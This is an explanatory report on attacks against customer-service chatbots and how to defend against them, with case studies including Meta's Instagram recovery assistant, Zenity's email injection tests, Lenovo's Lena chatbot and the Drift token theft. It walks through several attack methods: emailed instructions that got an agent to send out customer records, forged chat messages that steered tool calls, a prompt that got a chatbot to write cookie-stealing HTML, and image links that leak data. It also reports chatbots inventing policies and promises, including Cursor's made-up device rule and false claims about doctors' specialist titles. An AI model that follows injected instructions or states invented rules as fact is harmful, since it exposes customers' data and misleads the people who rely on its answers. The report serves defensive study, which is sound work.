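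At the end of May, instructions and videos spread through Telegram groups, and the takeovers became highly visible. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that attackers had briefly defaced the Instagram accounts of the Obama White House and a senior US Space Force official with pro-Iranian images. The attackers also claimed to have seized short account names with a resale value of more than $500,000. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, which first reported the takeovers, listed the cosmetics retailer Sephora among the victims. People who had lost their accounts told the site that they had no way to reach a human at Meta.

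Meta disabled the support tool on the day it discovered the attacks, removed the faulty code and cancelled the reset links the tool had sent. It then locked every account that might have been affected until the owner proved their identity, and told those owners to choose new passwords. The company said it would repair the address check before bringing the tool back, and that it was reviewing similar recovery systems on its other platforms.

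The Maine entry lists 20,225 people as affected. This figure is better read as a maximum, although Whittaker (2026), in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, gives it as a minimum. In its letter, Meta says it counted users whose password someone had reset through the tool, who had no two-factor authentication, and whose accounts an outsider had probably entered. Meta calls the count an upper bound because some of those logins may have come from the real owners, as The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts* also notes.

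An intruder could have read private messages and seen contact details and dates of birth. Meta said it didn't know what information, if any, the attackers had looked at.

### A persuaded chatbot or a missing check

Early coverage often described the attack as a con. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the telecoms company Lumen, told Krebs on Security that AI chatbots are as eager to help as human support staff and as easy to persuade and trick. Inside Retail, citing experts who spoke to Reuters, wrote that attackers had persuaded the chatbot to reset credentials without verifying anyone's identity.

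Simon Willison (2026), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", thought the Meta case hardly qualified as an example of it. In his view, Meta had connected a chatbot to its account recovery process in a way that let it skip to the final step. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* argued that Meta had automated account recovery without keeping the identity checks that human agents would routinely have carried out.

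Meta's letter supports the second reading. In it, Meta says the tool "functioned as intended" and blames a bug in "a separate code path" for the missing comparison of addresses. Meta promised to fix that comparison, and the letter mentions no change to the model. A video from the attackers, described by 404 Media, also supports this reading. It shows an attacker making a short, polite request to link a new email address, without telling a false story or trying to override the chatbot's instructions.

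There are reasons to be cautious about Meta's explanation. Meta has staked a great deal on AI, so it would rather blame a bug than admit that its AI gave away accounts. It is also hard to call a recovery tool sound when it was emailing reset links to strangers. It remains unclear from the letter whether Meta had told the model to ask for proof of identity. If it had, the model failed too.

Even so, the missing check explains the whole incident, and persuasion doesn't. A working check would have rejected the request even if the attacker had fully persuaded the chatbot. Without that check, even a model that no one could trick might have passed on the attacker's address, because people who have lost access to an old email account make the same request. Two-factor authentication similarly stopped the attack because it was a separate software check that didn't depend on the chatbot's assessment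 of the visitor.

The same goes for a shop that uses GPT or Claude for this job. If the shop's developers left out a comparison, using a model that resists injection better wouldn't add it.

Dan (2026) commented in *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* that a support chatbot should have the same access level as the person talking to it, not unrestricted access to the company's systems. This popular remedy works well for order lookups by logged-in customers, but less well for account recovery, because a locked-out person has no access level yet and the purpose of the conversation is to establish one.

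For most locked-out customers, the furniture shop can offer a reset tool that doesn't accept an email address. The model passes on the account name, and the software sends the link to the address it already has. Customers who can no longer open that mailbox need some other proof of identity, and a member of staff will probably have to examine it, which is slow. A security blog quoted by Krebs on Security described Instagram's earlier recovery process as weeks of exchanges with an automated ticketing system, and presumed that Meta built the assistant to spare people this. A shop with a queue of locked-out customers will feel the same pressure to skip the identity check.

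### Requests that arrive by email

Some companies connect the same kind of assistant to their support inbox. Emails arrive without a login session, and an attacker can send one of any length at any hour.

In early 2025, the security company Zenity built and tested a simplified copy of a customer service agent that the consultancy McKinsey had made in Copilot Studio and Microsoft had shown in a video. McKinsey's agent read incoming emails, filled in missing details from customer databases and forwarded each request to the right employee. *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records* (Mitchell, 2025) reports that Zenity connected its copy to a test version of the customer database Salesforce.

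In Zenity's *AgentFlayer*, researchers emailed instructions to the agent and first got it to reveal the names of its data sources and tools. They used those names to make it send them an entire internal file, which held only about ten rows in the copy. It then emailed them dozens of full customer records, as many as fitted in one message. Nobody at the fictional company had to open or approve anything.

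This was possible only because the design let the agent act on email from any address, look up any customer's record, and email what it found to outsiders. The job McKinsey designed the agent for required it to email only the company's own employees. If the software had enforced that limit, the injection could still have misdirected the agent, but the records would have stayed inside the company.

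Zenity attacked its own copy, so the test exposed no real customers and doesn't prove that McKinsey's agent would have behaved the same way. Zenity reported the problem to Microsoft on 21 February 2025. Microsoft rated it critical, released a fix on 24 April and paid an $8,000 reward. Zenity confirmed the next day that its attacks no longer worked.

Microsoft gave no details of the fix. Zenity concluded from its own tests that the main change was a filter that recognises injected instructions and blocks them before they reach the agent. It expects differently worded attacks to get through and, according to Mitchell, warned that more than 3,500 other public-facing agents were open to similar attacks. Zenity sells protection for AI agents, so it has an interest in saying this, but Tenable's test on the same platform, published almost eight months after the fix, supports it. A filter for suspicious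 text also wouldn't stop an agent that looks up any customer for anyone who asks.

Zenity recommends limiting who can trigger the agent, which works well when the senders are a few known colleagues. A shop's support inbox, however, has to accept email from strangers. The shop might identify the customer by the sender's address, but the sender supplies the address shown on an email, much like a customer number typed into a chat. *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) describes findings presented at the DEF CON security conference that some AI support agents acted on emails without properly verifying that the sender was the account holder.

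It is safer for the agent to answer general questions by email and reply to anything about a particular order with a link to the shop's login page. Logging in takes the customer a minute, but it gives the shop a session it can check.

### Choosing the arguments of a harmless tool

A tool that reads no customer data can still do harm if an attacker controls its inputs. Kaya and colleagues demonstrated this in their simulated water-bottle shop with a ready-made tool that posts to Slack, a workplace chat service. The chatbot was meant to post a short notice in a staff channel whenever a visitor mentioned the brand or a purchase. The model supplied two arguments to the tool, the channel and the topic.

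The simulated attacker tried to make the chatbot post a malicious link, in place of the topic, to a different channel, which the whole company could read. Employees would then see a link that seemed to come from their own company's software. The attempt counted as a success only if the model called the tool with both the attacker's channel and the attacker's link. The researchers used the same models, three system prompts and ten runs per combination as in their tests of typed and forged messages.

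| Models | How the attack arrived | Weak prompt | Hardened prompt | Specific prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (five) | Forged system message | 3.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| OpenAI (five) | Forged assistant message | 0.4 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| OpenAI (five) | Typed message | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Anthropic (three) | Forged assistant message | 7.3 | 9.0 | 10.0 |
| Anthropic (three) | Typed message | 3.3 | 4.0 | 3.3 |
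| Google (three) | Forged assistant message | 9.7 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Google (three) | Typed message | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

The figures are average successes out of ten. Hardening the system prompt had worked well against typed requests for unrelated work, but it did not help here. Typed attacks succeeded in 41 of 110 runs under the weak prompt, 42 under the hardened one and 41 under the specific one.

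Hardening the prompt sometimes made GPT-4o more likely to misuse the tool when it received a forged message. It never misused the tool under the weak prompt, whatever the message's role. Under the other two prompts, it misused the tool in all 20 runs with a forged system message and in 14 of 20 with a forged assistant message. A stricter prompt may make a model pay more attention to anything that looks like an official instruction, including a forged one, but the experiment wasn't designed to test that.

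The averages for typed messages again combine two very different groups of models. The three Gemini models and Claude 3.5 Haiku misused the tool in all 120 runs, while the other seven models did so in four of 210. Claude Sonnet 4 never misused the tool after a typed message but always did after a forged assistant message, so a shop using it would have depended entirely on its plugin to protect the chat history. Anthropic's models had been better than OpenAI's at keeping the system prompt secret and staying on topic, but they were worse at resisting tool misuse. The ranking of providers may well be different for newer models.

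Kaya and colleagues conclude that protecting a chatbot's role and protecting its tools are largely separate jobs. The plugin they copied puts instructions for each tool in the system prompt, explaining when to use the tool and how to fill in its arguments. The general rules about staying in role had left these instructions unchanged, so the researchers had a language model rewrite them. The model added a general rule to ignore any message that tells the chatbot to call the tool or alter its arguments, along with specific rules for each tool. The rules for the Slack tool limited the chatbot to the channel and topics the operator had configured.

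When the researchers repeated their experiments with the new instructions, attack success rates fell by 40% to 75%. The typed messages had worked 37% of the time on average, so a drop of that size would lower their success rate to between about 9% and 22%. That is a large reduction for a few added sentences, but few plugins offered anything similar. The maker of the most popular plugin tightened its default system prompts after hearing from the researchers, but its default tool instructions were still insecure when they published.

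An attack that works one time in ten is still usable, because a visitor can reopen the chat window and retry. The shop could have fixed the Slack tool completely without relying on the model. It only wanted notices about two topics in one channel, so its software could have stored the channel itself, accepted only those two topics and rejected every other call. That would have blocked the attacker's link on both Gemini and GPT-4o.

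Some tools have to accept free text, such as a web search query or a note that hands a customer over to an employee. The shop still has to rely partly on the wording of these tools' instructions, although its software can remove links from the note before the employee sees it.

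## Displayed replies, stored transcripts and access keys

Even when a chatbot has no tools, other software processes its replies. The furniture shop's server sends each reply to the customer's browser, which turns it into formatted text with links and pictures. The server also stores a copy, which a support agent may open hours later in a different program. A reply that looks harmless to a reader can still do damage in the browser or the agent's program.

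### How a reply becomes code

A web page mixes its content with HTML tags, and some tags make the browser run a program. If a site inserts an outsider's text into a page unchanged, the outsider can include such a tag. The browser can't tell who wrote which part of the page, so it runs the outsider's program with the same access as the site's own code. This is called cross-site scripting, or XSS, and websites had this problem long before language models existed.

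The program can read the page and send requests in the user's name. It may also be able to read the session cookie, a small piece of data the browser stores to prove that the user has logged in. Someone who steals a working cookie can usually enter the site as that user without a password.

A shop has to treat its chatbot's replies as untrusted text, just as web developers have learned to treat whatever visitors type. Although the model comes from the shop's own supplier and follows the shop's own instructions, a visitor can ask it to write HTML, or someone can plant the same request in a review that the model reads. The reply may therefore contain exactly what an outsider wanted.

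### Lenovo's support assistant

The computer maker Lenovo had a customer-service chatbot called Lena, which ran on GPT-4. In August 2025, researchers at the news site Cybernews reported that a single message of 400 characters had been enough to make it expose session cookies. AI Incident Database's *Lenovo “Lena” AI Chatbot Exploited via XSS Prompt Injection* (2025) reproduces their account, which describes these events:

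1. The message asked for a laptop's specifications and for an answer in HTML that included the researchers' code.
2. Lena wrote the HTML, and Lenovo's server saved it in the conversation history with the code intact.
3. When a browser opened the conversation, the code ran and sent the user's session cookies to an outside server.
4. After a request for a human, a support agent opened the same conversation. The code ran again in the agent's browser and sent the agent's cookies.

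Eurostar's chat window had a display flaw similar to Lenovo's, but the code appeared only in the researcher's own chat. At Lenovo, the code reached an employee through the stored copy of the chat.

The Cybernews account moves between what the researchers did and what "an attacker" could do, so its claims need separating.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Lena would put an outsider's code in a reply | Demonstrated |
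| The code ran when the conversation opened and exposed session cookies | Demonstrated |
| The same thing happened in a support agent's browser | Stated as fact, with no details of a test on a real agent |
| A stolen cookie would let an attacker into the support platform and other customers' chats | Inferred |
| Other code could record keystrokes, show agents false messages or send them to a fake login page | Inferred from what such code can usually do |
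| An attacker might run system commands, install backdoors and reach other computers | Speculation, which the researchers said they had not tried |

The inference about the support platform is reasonable, because a session cookie lets a user in without a password. The last claim is much weaker, because browsers normally confine a page's code to the browser. Taking over the computer would require a second flaw, and Cybernews didn't describe one.

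There is no evidence that criminals used the flaw. Fisher (2025), in *Lenovo’s Customer Service AI Chatbot Got Tricked Into Revealing Sensitive Information*, found nothing to suggest that they had accessed customer data, and CPO Magazine's *Researchers Able to Abuse Lenovo’s “People-Pleasing” AI Chatbot* says it is unclear whether anyone exploited the flaw before the researchers reported it. However, *Lenovo AI Chatbot Vulnerability Exposes Users to Cyberattacks* (2025), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, classes the case as one in which harm occurred. An AI system wrote that classification, and it labelled one news article about the same flaw as only a potential hazard.

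Lenovo fixed the problem before Cybernews published. In a statement printed in Security Boulevard's *Flaw in Too-Trusting Lenovo Chatbot Could Have Let Hackers In* (2025), the company said it had "implemented corrective actions". It didn't say what it had changed, so outsiders can't tell whether Lenovo now sanitizes Lena's replies or only blocks messages like the one in the test.

### Cleaning the reply before anyone sees it

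The standard fix for cross-site scripting is to escape the text. The software replaces the characters that open and close a tag with codes for displaying them, so the browser shows the tag as ordinary text instead of acting on it. If the furniture chatbot only needs to write sentences, this is enough to stop a reply from running code. If the shop also wants bold type and links, its software can allow a short list of harmless elements and discard the rest.

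Every program that displays the reply needs this protection, including the agent's screen and the plugin's dashboard. Different teams or companies may have written these programs, and protecting the chat window does not protect the dashboard. Cybernews also advises cleaning text before storing it. That gives some protection to programs whose developers forgot to clean the text they display, but text that is safe in one program may not be safe in another, so each program still has to do its own cleaning.

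Cybernews also recommends limiting the length of visitors' messages and the characters they may contain. These limits protect a chatbot less than an ordinary web form, because a visitor can describe the HTML in plain words and the model will supply the tags. Some of the plugins that Kaya and colleagues studied strip or alter special characters in visitors' messages, so the researchers wrote their attacks without them. Many of those attacks still got the chatbot to reveal its prompt or misuse a tool.

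Browsers offer a second layer of protection. A site can use a Content Security Policy to tell the browser where a page may load scripts, images and fonts from. A strict policy also blocks code written directly into the page, provided the shop's developers keep their own code in separate files. Such a policy would probably have stopped the code in Lena's reply. The shop can also mark its session cookies as unreadable by page code. This prevents hostile code from stealing the cookies, though it could still act in the agent's name while the page is open.

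### Private data in links and images

A reply can leak data through an image, even if it contains no code. To show the image, the browser requests it from the server named in the image's address, and the rest of that address can contain almost any text. If the address includes a customer's name and order number, whoever runs that server receives both as soon as the reply appears. The customer doesn't have to click anything and may notice only a broken picture.

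Suppose a logged-in customer asks the furniture chatbot about the oak table and an earlier order. The request to the model then contains the customer's order details and may also contain a planted review. If the model follows an instruction in the review to add an image with those details in its address, the customer's browser sends them to the attacker's server when it loads the image. The identity checks on the order lookup tool don't prevent this, because the tool returned only the customer's own order. Cybernews used a similar method to send data out in the Lenovo test, where the code put the cookies into the address of a request.

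A link can carry the same data, but someone usually has to click it, except in some email programs and workplace chat services that open links automatically to show a preview or check for malware.

The shop can close this route by restricting the addresses that a reply may use. For images, it can allow only its own server, in both the software that displays the reply and the Content Security Policy. The model may still write the attacker's address, but the browser won't request it. The policy generally doesn't stop a customer from following a link, so the display software also has to remove links to unapproved sites.

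In a stricter design, the model outputs a product number instead of a web address, and the shop's software checks the number against the catalogue and builds the link. This keeps the customer's details out of the address. The design suits a furniture shop's chatbot, which mostly links to the shop's own products, better than a chatbot that searches the web.

The list of approved sites has to be short, because an attacker could use any approved site where anyone can set up a page and see who requests it. The shop also has to keep control of its own domains, which is why Salesforce's repair of the ForcedLeak flaw included securing an expired domain. If the shop emails replies, it has to clean them first, because its browser policy doesn't apply in the customer's email program.

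### What transcripts and page code give away

Customers put personal information into chats, often more than the chatbot needs. Kaya and colleagues found live chatbots that revealed email addresses and past customer-service conversations, though they don't say how many. They attribute the problem to operators customising chatbots with their own data. None of the plugins had a built-in filter for personal information, which left the filtering to website owners with little expertise. A shop that wants its chatbot to learn from old conversations can rewrite the useful answers as general advice and keep the conversations out of the index.

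The transcripts can also be too incomplete for an investigation, because the plugin dashboards generally left out retrieved passages and forged system messages. To find out why the furniture chatbot suddenly recommends a rival, the operator needs the complete request as the model received it, including the message roles, the source of each passage and any tool calls.

That fuller record contains more personal data than a simple transcript, so it does more harm if someone steals it. The shop has to balance that risk against the record's usefulness to investigators, for example by letting only a few employees read the full records and deleting them after a few weeks. Removing card numbers and passwords before storage takes away almost nothing an investigator needs.

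Some plugins also exposed secrets in the page itself. Visitors can use their browser's built-in tools to read everything a site sends to it. One plugin made the visitor's browser contact OpenAI directly, so the site had to send the browser the operator's API key in plain text. Kaya and colleagues found the plugin on 133 websites in August 2024 and 203 in April 2025.

Anyone who copied such a key could use OpenAI's models at the operator's expense until the credit ran out. They could bypass the chatbot, including its system prompt and any limit on messages. The plugin's maker only partly fixed the problem, even after the researchers contacted it again. The key belongs on the server, and the browser should connect only to that server. An operator who moves an exposed key there must also replace it, since any copies will still work.

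Exposed system prompts were more common. The four plugins that showed them in plain text were on about 1,200 sites in April 2025, though the maker of the most widely used of the four fixed this promptly after hearing from the researchers. The most popular plugin in the whole study instead exposed the tools each chatbot could use in its page code, so Kaya and colleagues could count the chatbots with active tools without sending them any messages. An attacker could have used the same code to find chatbots with access to orders or email.

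### The theft of Drift's access tokens

In August 2025, attackers stole customer records from many companies through a website chatbot called Drift. They used its connections to other services and didn't have to chat with it. Drift belongs to the software company Salesloft, and businesses use it mainly to handle sales enquiries on their sites. Many connect it to Salesforce, where they keep customer records and support cases. The connection relies on an OAuth token, a credential that lets one online service use another without a password. Drift stored these tokens for its customers.

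The attackers first got into Salesloft's account at GitHub, a service where developers store code. They had access between March and June 2025, according to an investigation by Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, that is summarised in Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*. The attackers downloaded code and added a guest user. They then entered Drift's systems on Amazon's cloud and took the customers' tokens. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) explains that Salesloft had kept the secrets for deploying its software in GitHub, so the security of its cloud systems depended on that account. The company's summaries don't explain how the attackers got into the GitHub account.

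Larsen, Lin and colleagues at Google (2025) reported in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the attackers used the tokens from 8 August until at least 18 August to export large amounts of data from Salesforce. They then searched the data for passwords and keys to other systems, which seem to have been their main target. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens on 20 August.

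Salesloft initially indicated that the theft affected only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the attackers had also stolen tokens for Drift's email product and used them on 9 August to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google then advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as stolen.

Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company that used Drift on its website, published a detailed account of its losses. The attackers entered its Salesforce system on 12 August and spent several days studying how it was organised. On 17 August, they copied the text of its support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job. Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from the remaining logs. Salesforce and Salesloft didn't notify Cloudflare until 23 August.

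The stolen text included messages and contact details but no attachments. Cloudflare doesn't ask customers to send passwords or keys in support cases, but some had. Its staff searched the text and found 104 working credentials for Cloudflare's own services. They replaced all of them and saw no sign of misuse. A furniture shop's transcripts might similarly contain a card number or a door code for the delivery driver.

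Estimates of the number of victims vary because they count different things. Austin Larsen of Google told CyberScoop of "over 700 potentially impacted organizations" (*Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*), while Salesforce spoke of a "small number of customers". By early September, 22 companies had confirmed that the breach affected them, according to The Hacker News (2025). An extortion group claimed to have taken 1.5 billion records from 760 companies, according to *ShinyHunters claims 1.5 billion Salesforce records stolen in Drift hacks* (Dissent, 2025). Extortionists have a reason to exaggerate, but the group's company count is close to Google's. Cloudflare also puts the number of affected organisations in the hundreds, which is probably the right order of magnitude, but the number of stolen records is much less certain.

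Google, Salesloft and Cloudflare do not mention prompt injection in their first-hand accounts. The attackers did not need to mislead a model because the tokens gave them direct access to the data, so a stricter system prompt or a more resistant model would not have stopped them.

Narrower tokens could have limited the damage. A chatbot that passes on enquiries has to create records in Salesforce, but it rarely needs to export every old support case. Cloudflare recommends giving each outside product only the access it needs, accepting its credentials only from known internet addresses and watching for unusually large exports. Salesloft published separate lists of the addresses that genuine Drift traffic comes from and those the attackers had used. A customer that accepted Drift's token only from the genuine addresses would have blocked the known attacks, but might not have blocked any requests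 sent through Drift's own cloud systems, which the attackers had also entered.

Drift customers had made their Salesforce data depend on the security of Salesloft's cloud, though SpecterOps suggests most probably saw Drift as just another approved app. Any shop depends on its plugin company's security in the same way if that company holds the keys to its calendar, staff chat or order system. The number of companies involved can also grow after the shop has signed up. In the first half of 2026, Salesloft added three outside companies, including another chatbot maker, Ada, to those that process data for its services, which include Drift.

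This kind of attack has continued, and it also affects services other than chatbots. Millward (2026), in *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations*, reports that in June 2026 an attacker used Klue, a market-intelligence service, to get into the Salesforce data of its customers, including security companies.

Salesloft took Drift offline from 5 to 16 September 2025, which removed the chatbot from its customers' websites but didn't cancel every credential it used. Salesloft could invalidate the OAuth tokens it managed centrally, but customers who had connected Drift to other software with their own API keys had to revoke those keys themselves.

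## False promises and unpaid use

A chatbot can tell a customer something false that the company has to honor or pay for, and it can do work for strangers at the company's expense. Both can happen even if the chatbot has no tools that could reset a stranger's password, as Meta's assistant did, and no customer data to leak.

### Air Canada's bereavement fares

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt looked on Air Canada's website for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its support chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the reply linked to a page with the airline's policy, which did not allow claims after travel.

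Moffatt bought full-price tickets both ways and applied for the reduction within a week. In February 2023, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still refused the refund.

British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, settled the dispute in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) and treated it as a case of negligent misrepresentation. To prove this, a customer has to show that the company owed them a duty of care and negligently said something untrue or misleading, and that they reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result.

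Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. The tribunal said this amounted to claiming that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, a claim that news reports often attribute to the airline itself. The tribunal called the argument "a remarkable submission" and held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot.

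The airline also pointed out that the correct rule was one click away. The tribunal replied that customers have no reason to trust one part of a website more than another, or to check one against the other. A third defence, based on contract terms, failed because Air Canada never submitted the relevant ones.

The tribunal awarded C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees. The damages appear to be C$10 too low. The two tickets cost C$794.98 and C$845.38, a total of C$1,640.36, but the tribunal used C$1,630.36.

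The Air Canada ruling is famous, but it binds no other court, and the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which issued it, states that its decisions set no precedent even for its own members. The chatbot also isn't known to have used a model like GPT-4 or Claude. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked, and the conversation took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The tribunal's reasoning doesn't depend on the technology, though, so it would apply equally to a language model.

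### A dollar for a Chevrolet

In December 2023, a programmer noticed that a chatbot on the website of a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, was advertised as running on ChatGPT. The software company Fullpath made the chatbot, which used GPT-4, according to Motor1's *We Tried To Buy A $1 Ford Bronco From AI Chatbots*. The programmer asked it for a Python script and got one. According to Futurism, screenshots spread and other visitors joined in. One got the chatbot to agree to sell a new Chevrolet Tahoe for $1 and to call this a "legally binding offer".

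The chatbot's deal was almost certainly not binding. Business Insider, in an article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, noted that it had no legal force. Fullpath quickly shut the chatbot down on that dealer's site. No court considered the deal, but Moffatt's case suggests why a claim based on it would probably fail. Moffatt believed a plausible answer and spent money because of it, whereas a visitor who steers a chatbot into an absurd statement hasn't relied on anything it said.

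Unprovoked errors are likely to be the more expensive ones. In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI program for writing code, were logged out when they switched between devices. One asked support why and got an email from "Sam", who said that Cursor worked with one device per subscription "as a core security feature", according to eWeek. Sam was a chatbot, and the rule didn't exist. Fortune reported a wave of cancellations but gave no count. Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy* quotes the apology from co-founder Michael Truell, who said that customers could use as many machines as they liked and that the company was checking whether a recent security change had caused the logouts.

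A filter for hostile messages would not have helped Cursor, because the customer had asked an ordinary question. The invented rule was also believable, since many software companies limit how many devices a customer can use.

A BMW dealer's chatbot in Toronto made a similar mistake when it offered a customer C$27,162.79 for a used BMW X3. The dealer then withdrew the offer. Carscoops' *A BMW Dealership Let An AI Make Offers, It Cost Them $7,000* reports that, according to the dealer, the AI had mistakenly used the customer's loan balance as the offer price. The dealer reinstated the offer only after the broadcaster CBC called, and the customer, who hadn't known that the messages came from an AI, accepted it. The case therefore leaves open whether the chatbot's offer was legally binding. The dealer now has employees make all such offers.

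### Later rulings

The most detailed judgment so far comes from Germany. On 12 May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company run by two doctors known from television. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW brought the case and has published the judgment. It had asked the company's chatbot whether the two were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The chatbot answered that they were, and in reply to two further questions gave them two other specialist titles that don't exist. Neither doctor had completed any specialist training.

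Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, that an outside firm had built it, and that the website text it drew on contained no false claims. The court rejected these defences. It regarded the chatbot as a technical means of talking to customers and thought the company had enough control over it, since the company had fixed it easily. After the association's warning letter, the company instructed the chatbot to answer questions about specialist titles neutrally and added a filter that removed the German word for "specialist" from its replies. The court thought the company could have done this before launch, because prospective patients were obviously going to ask about qualifications.

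The company also argued that people know AI makes mistakes and check what it tells them. The court found no basis for this and thought that many consumers trust a computer's answer more than a person's. It ordered the company to stop making the claims or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. It did not decide whether a company is liable for false answers that a visitor provokes with leading questions, as in the Chevrolet incident.

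The court allowed its judgment to be appealed to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, and in June CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) listed the case as not final.

A Chinese court reached a different result on different facts. A man named Liang asked an AI application about a university, and it invented a campus. When Liang objected, it promised him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if it was wrong and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there for nearly 10,000 yuan. The court dismissed the claim in January 2026, and Sixth Tone quotes its reasoning that the AI lacks "civil subject status", meaning it isn't a legal person. The law firm Gowling WLG describes the Chinese approach as based on fault, with some tolerance for inaccuracy.

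Neither the Canadian tribunal nor the Chinese court treated the AI as a legal person. The tribunal therefore treated the chatbot's statement as the airline's own, while the court concluded that the AI couldn't make a promise. The defendants also differed. Liang sued the developer of an AI application over information about a university the developer didn't run, whereas Air Canada had misdescribed its own fares to a paying customer. A furniture shop whose chatbot invents a return policy is in much the same position as Air Canada.

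DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) found no comparable US decision as of June. A California statute bars a company that used an AI system from defending a civil claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. DLA Piper suggests that courts may be moving towards strict liability in practice, meaning that a company is liable for its chatbot's false statements however careful it was. Two rulings are weak evidence of such a shift, and the Canadian one rested on a finding of carelessness. Air Canada had offered no evidence of how it tested its chatbot, and a company with good records might have done better.

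### Why strangers use a shop's chatbot

Visitors got the Watsonville car dealership's chatbot to write code before it agreed to sell anyone a car. A general model can do far more than answer questions about cars or furniture, and visitors can use it through a shop's chatbot without an account or a subscription. In Kaya and colleagues' simulated shop, typed requests for unrelated work mostly failed, but real visitors can keep rewording theirs.

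It is hard to tell how common this is. CIO.com's *AI token freeloaders are coming for your customer support chatbot* (2026) looked into examples circulating on social media. Its reporters got Amazon's shopping chatbot to perform a small coding task and write a recipe for spaghetti bolognese. The most famous example, from the restaurant chain Chipotle, may be fake. Chipotle told CIO.com that someone had doctored the image and that its chatbot didn't use generative AI and couldn't write code.

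Experts interviewed by CIO.com disagreed about the motive for this unpaid use. Justin St-Maurice of Info-Tech Research Group asked why anyone would bother when ChatGPT has a free version. Nik Kale, who sits on the programme committee of an AI security workshop, said that free accounts soon run into limits, while many company chatbots have none.

Brejlová, in *Váš firemní chatbot může pracovat pro hackery*, reports a demonstration in Prague by Chema Alonso, a vice president at Cloudflare. Alonso had a comics shop's chatbot write a program, a biscuit recipe and a science fiction story. He warned that an abuser could offer the same free capacity to other people at the shop's expense.

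### What it costs

Providers charge separately for input tokens (everything the software sends to the model) and output tokens (what the model writes). If a request has $n_{in}$ input and $n_{out}$ output tokens, and the prices per million are $p_{in}$ and $p_{out}$, it costs

$$\frac{n_{in}\,p_{in} + n_{out}\,p_{out}}{1{,}000{,}000}.$$

Suppose the furniture shop uses Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic launched at $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens. Each request includes 3,000 tokens of instructions, retrieved passages and questions. Kale puts an ordinary support exchange at 200 to 300 tokens and a request for a short program at more than 2,000, which gives a rough idea of how long the replies are.

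| Request | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question about delivery | 3,000 | 200 | $0.004 |
| Python program | 3,000 | 2,000 | $0.013 |
| Python program, after ten others in the same chat | 23,000 | 2,000 | $0.033 |

The last row costs more because the request includes the earlier conversation.

Kale estimates that a coding request costs about ten times as much as a support question. In this example, it costs just over three times as much, because both include the same 3,000 tokens of input. If the shop handles 1,000 messages a day and 5% are coding requests, those requests make up 15% of the bill but add only 45 cents a day. Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research, also interviewed by CIO.com, thinks that 5% to 8% of traffic could account for a quarter of spending or more. That is possible if the chats are long, but neither expert cited measurements.

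So a few curious visitors cost a small shop little, but a script sending one coding request per second, each in a new chat, would cost $1,123 a day at these prices. CIO.com calls a deliberate attack of this kind "denial of wallet". If the shop has paid in advance, the chatbot stops working when the credit runs out, which limits the bill. Some chatbots in Kaya and colleagues' spot check had run out of credit and stopped working, though nobody knows whether abuse was the cause.

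Unpaid use may affect large companies less. Nader Henein, an analyst at Gartner, told CIO.com that most of them pay a flat rate or run their own models. A shop with a plugin and its own API key pays for every token.

### Limits and what they cost honest customers

| Limit | Effect on abuse | Cost to honest customers |
|---|---|---|
| Messages per visitor | Stops a simple script; an attacker with many network addresses can get around it | People who share an office or mobile network may use up each other's allowance |
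| Length of each reply | Makes each request cheaper; an abuser can split a task into parts | Cuts off long answers, such as assembly instructions |
| Login | Ties use to an account that the shop can block | Turns away people who want to ask something before they buy |
| Spending cap | Puts a firm ceiling on the loss | Takes the chatbot away from everyone once the money is gone |
| Topic limits | Deter casual misuse; determined visitors may still get through | Sometimes refuse a fair question, such as how to convert inches to centimetres |

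Only a spending cap among these measures bounds the total loss, but on its own it gives an attacker an easy way to shut off the shop's support. The script above would use up a cap of $20 a day in 26 minutes. A limit of 30 messages a day per visitor makes that harder, because the script would have to pass as 2,880 different visitors to send a full day's requests.

The per-visitor limit doesn't have to annoy people. tianpan.co's *Free Tier Abuse Economics* (2026) recommends allowing short bursts of heavy use under a daily cost ceiling for each account, so someone can paste in a long document without hitting a limit. A furniture customer might similarly send eight questions in five minutes and then none for a month.

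Some companies add a second model that checks whether a question is on topic. The check also uses tokens, and it delays the answer unless both models run at the same time. Kale prefers to watch how many tokens each session uses, which reveals unusual chats without blocking anybody in advance.

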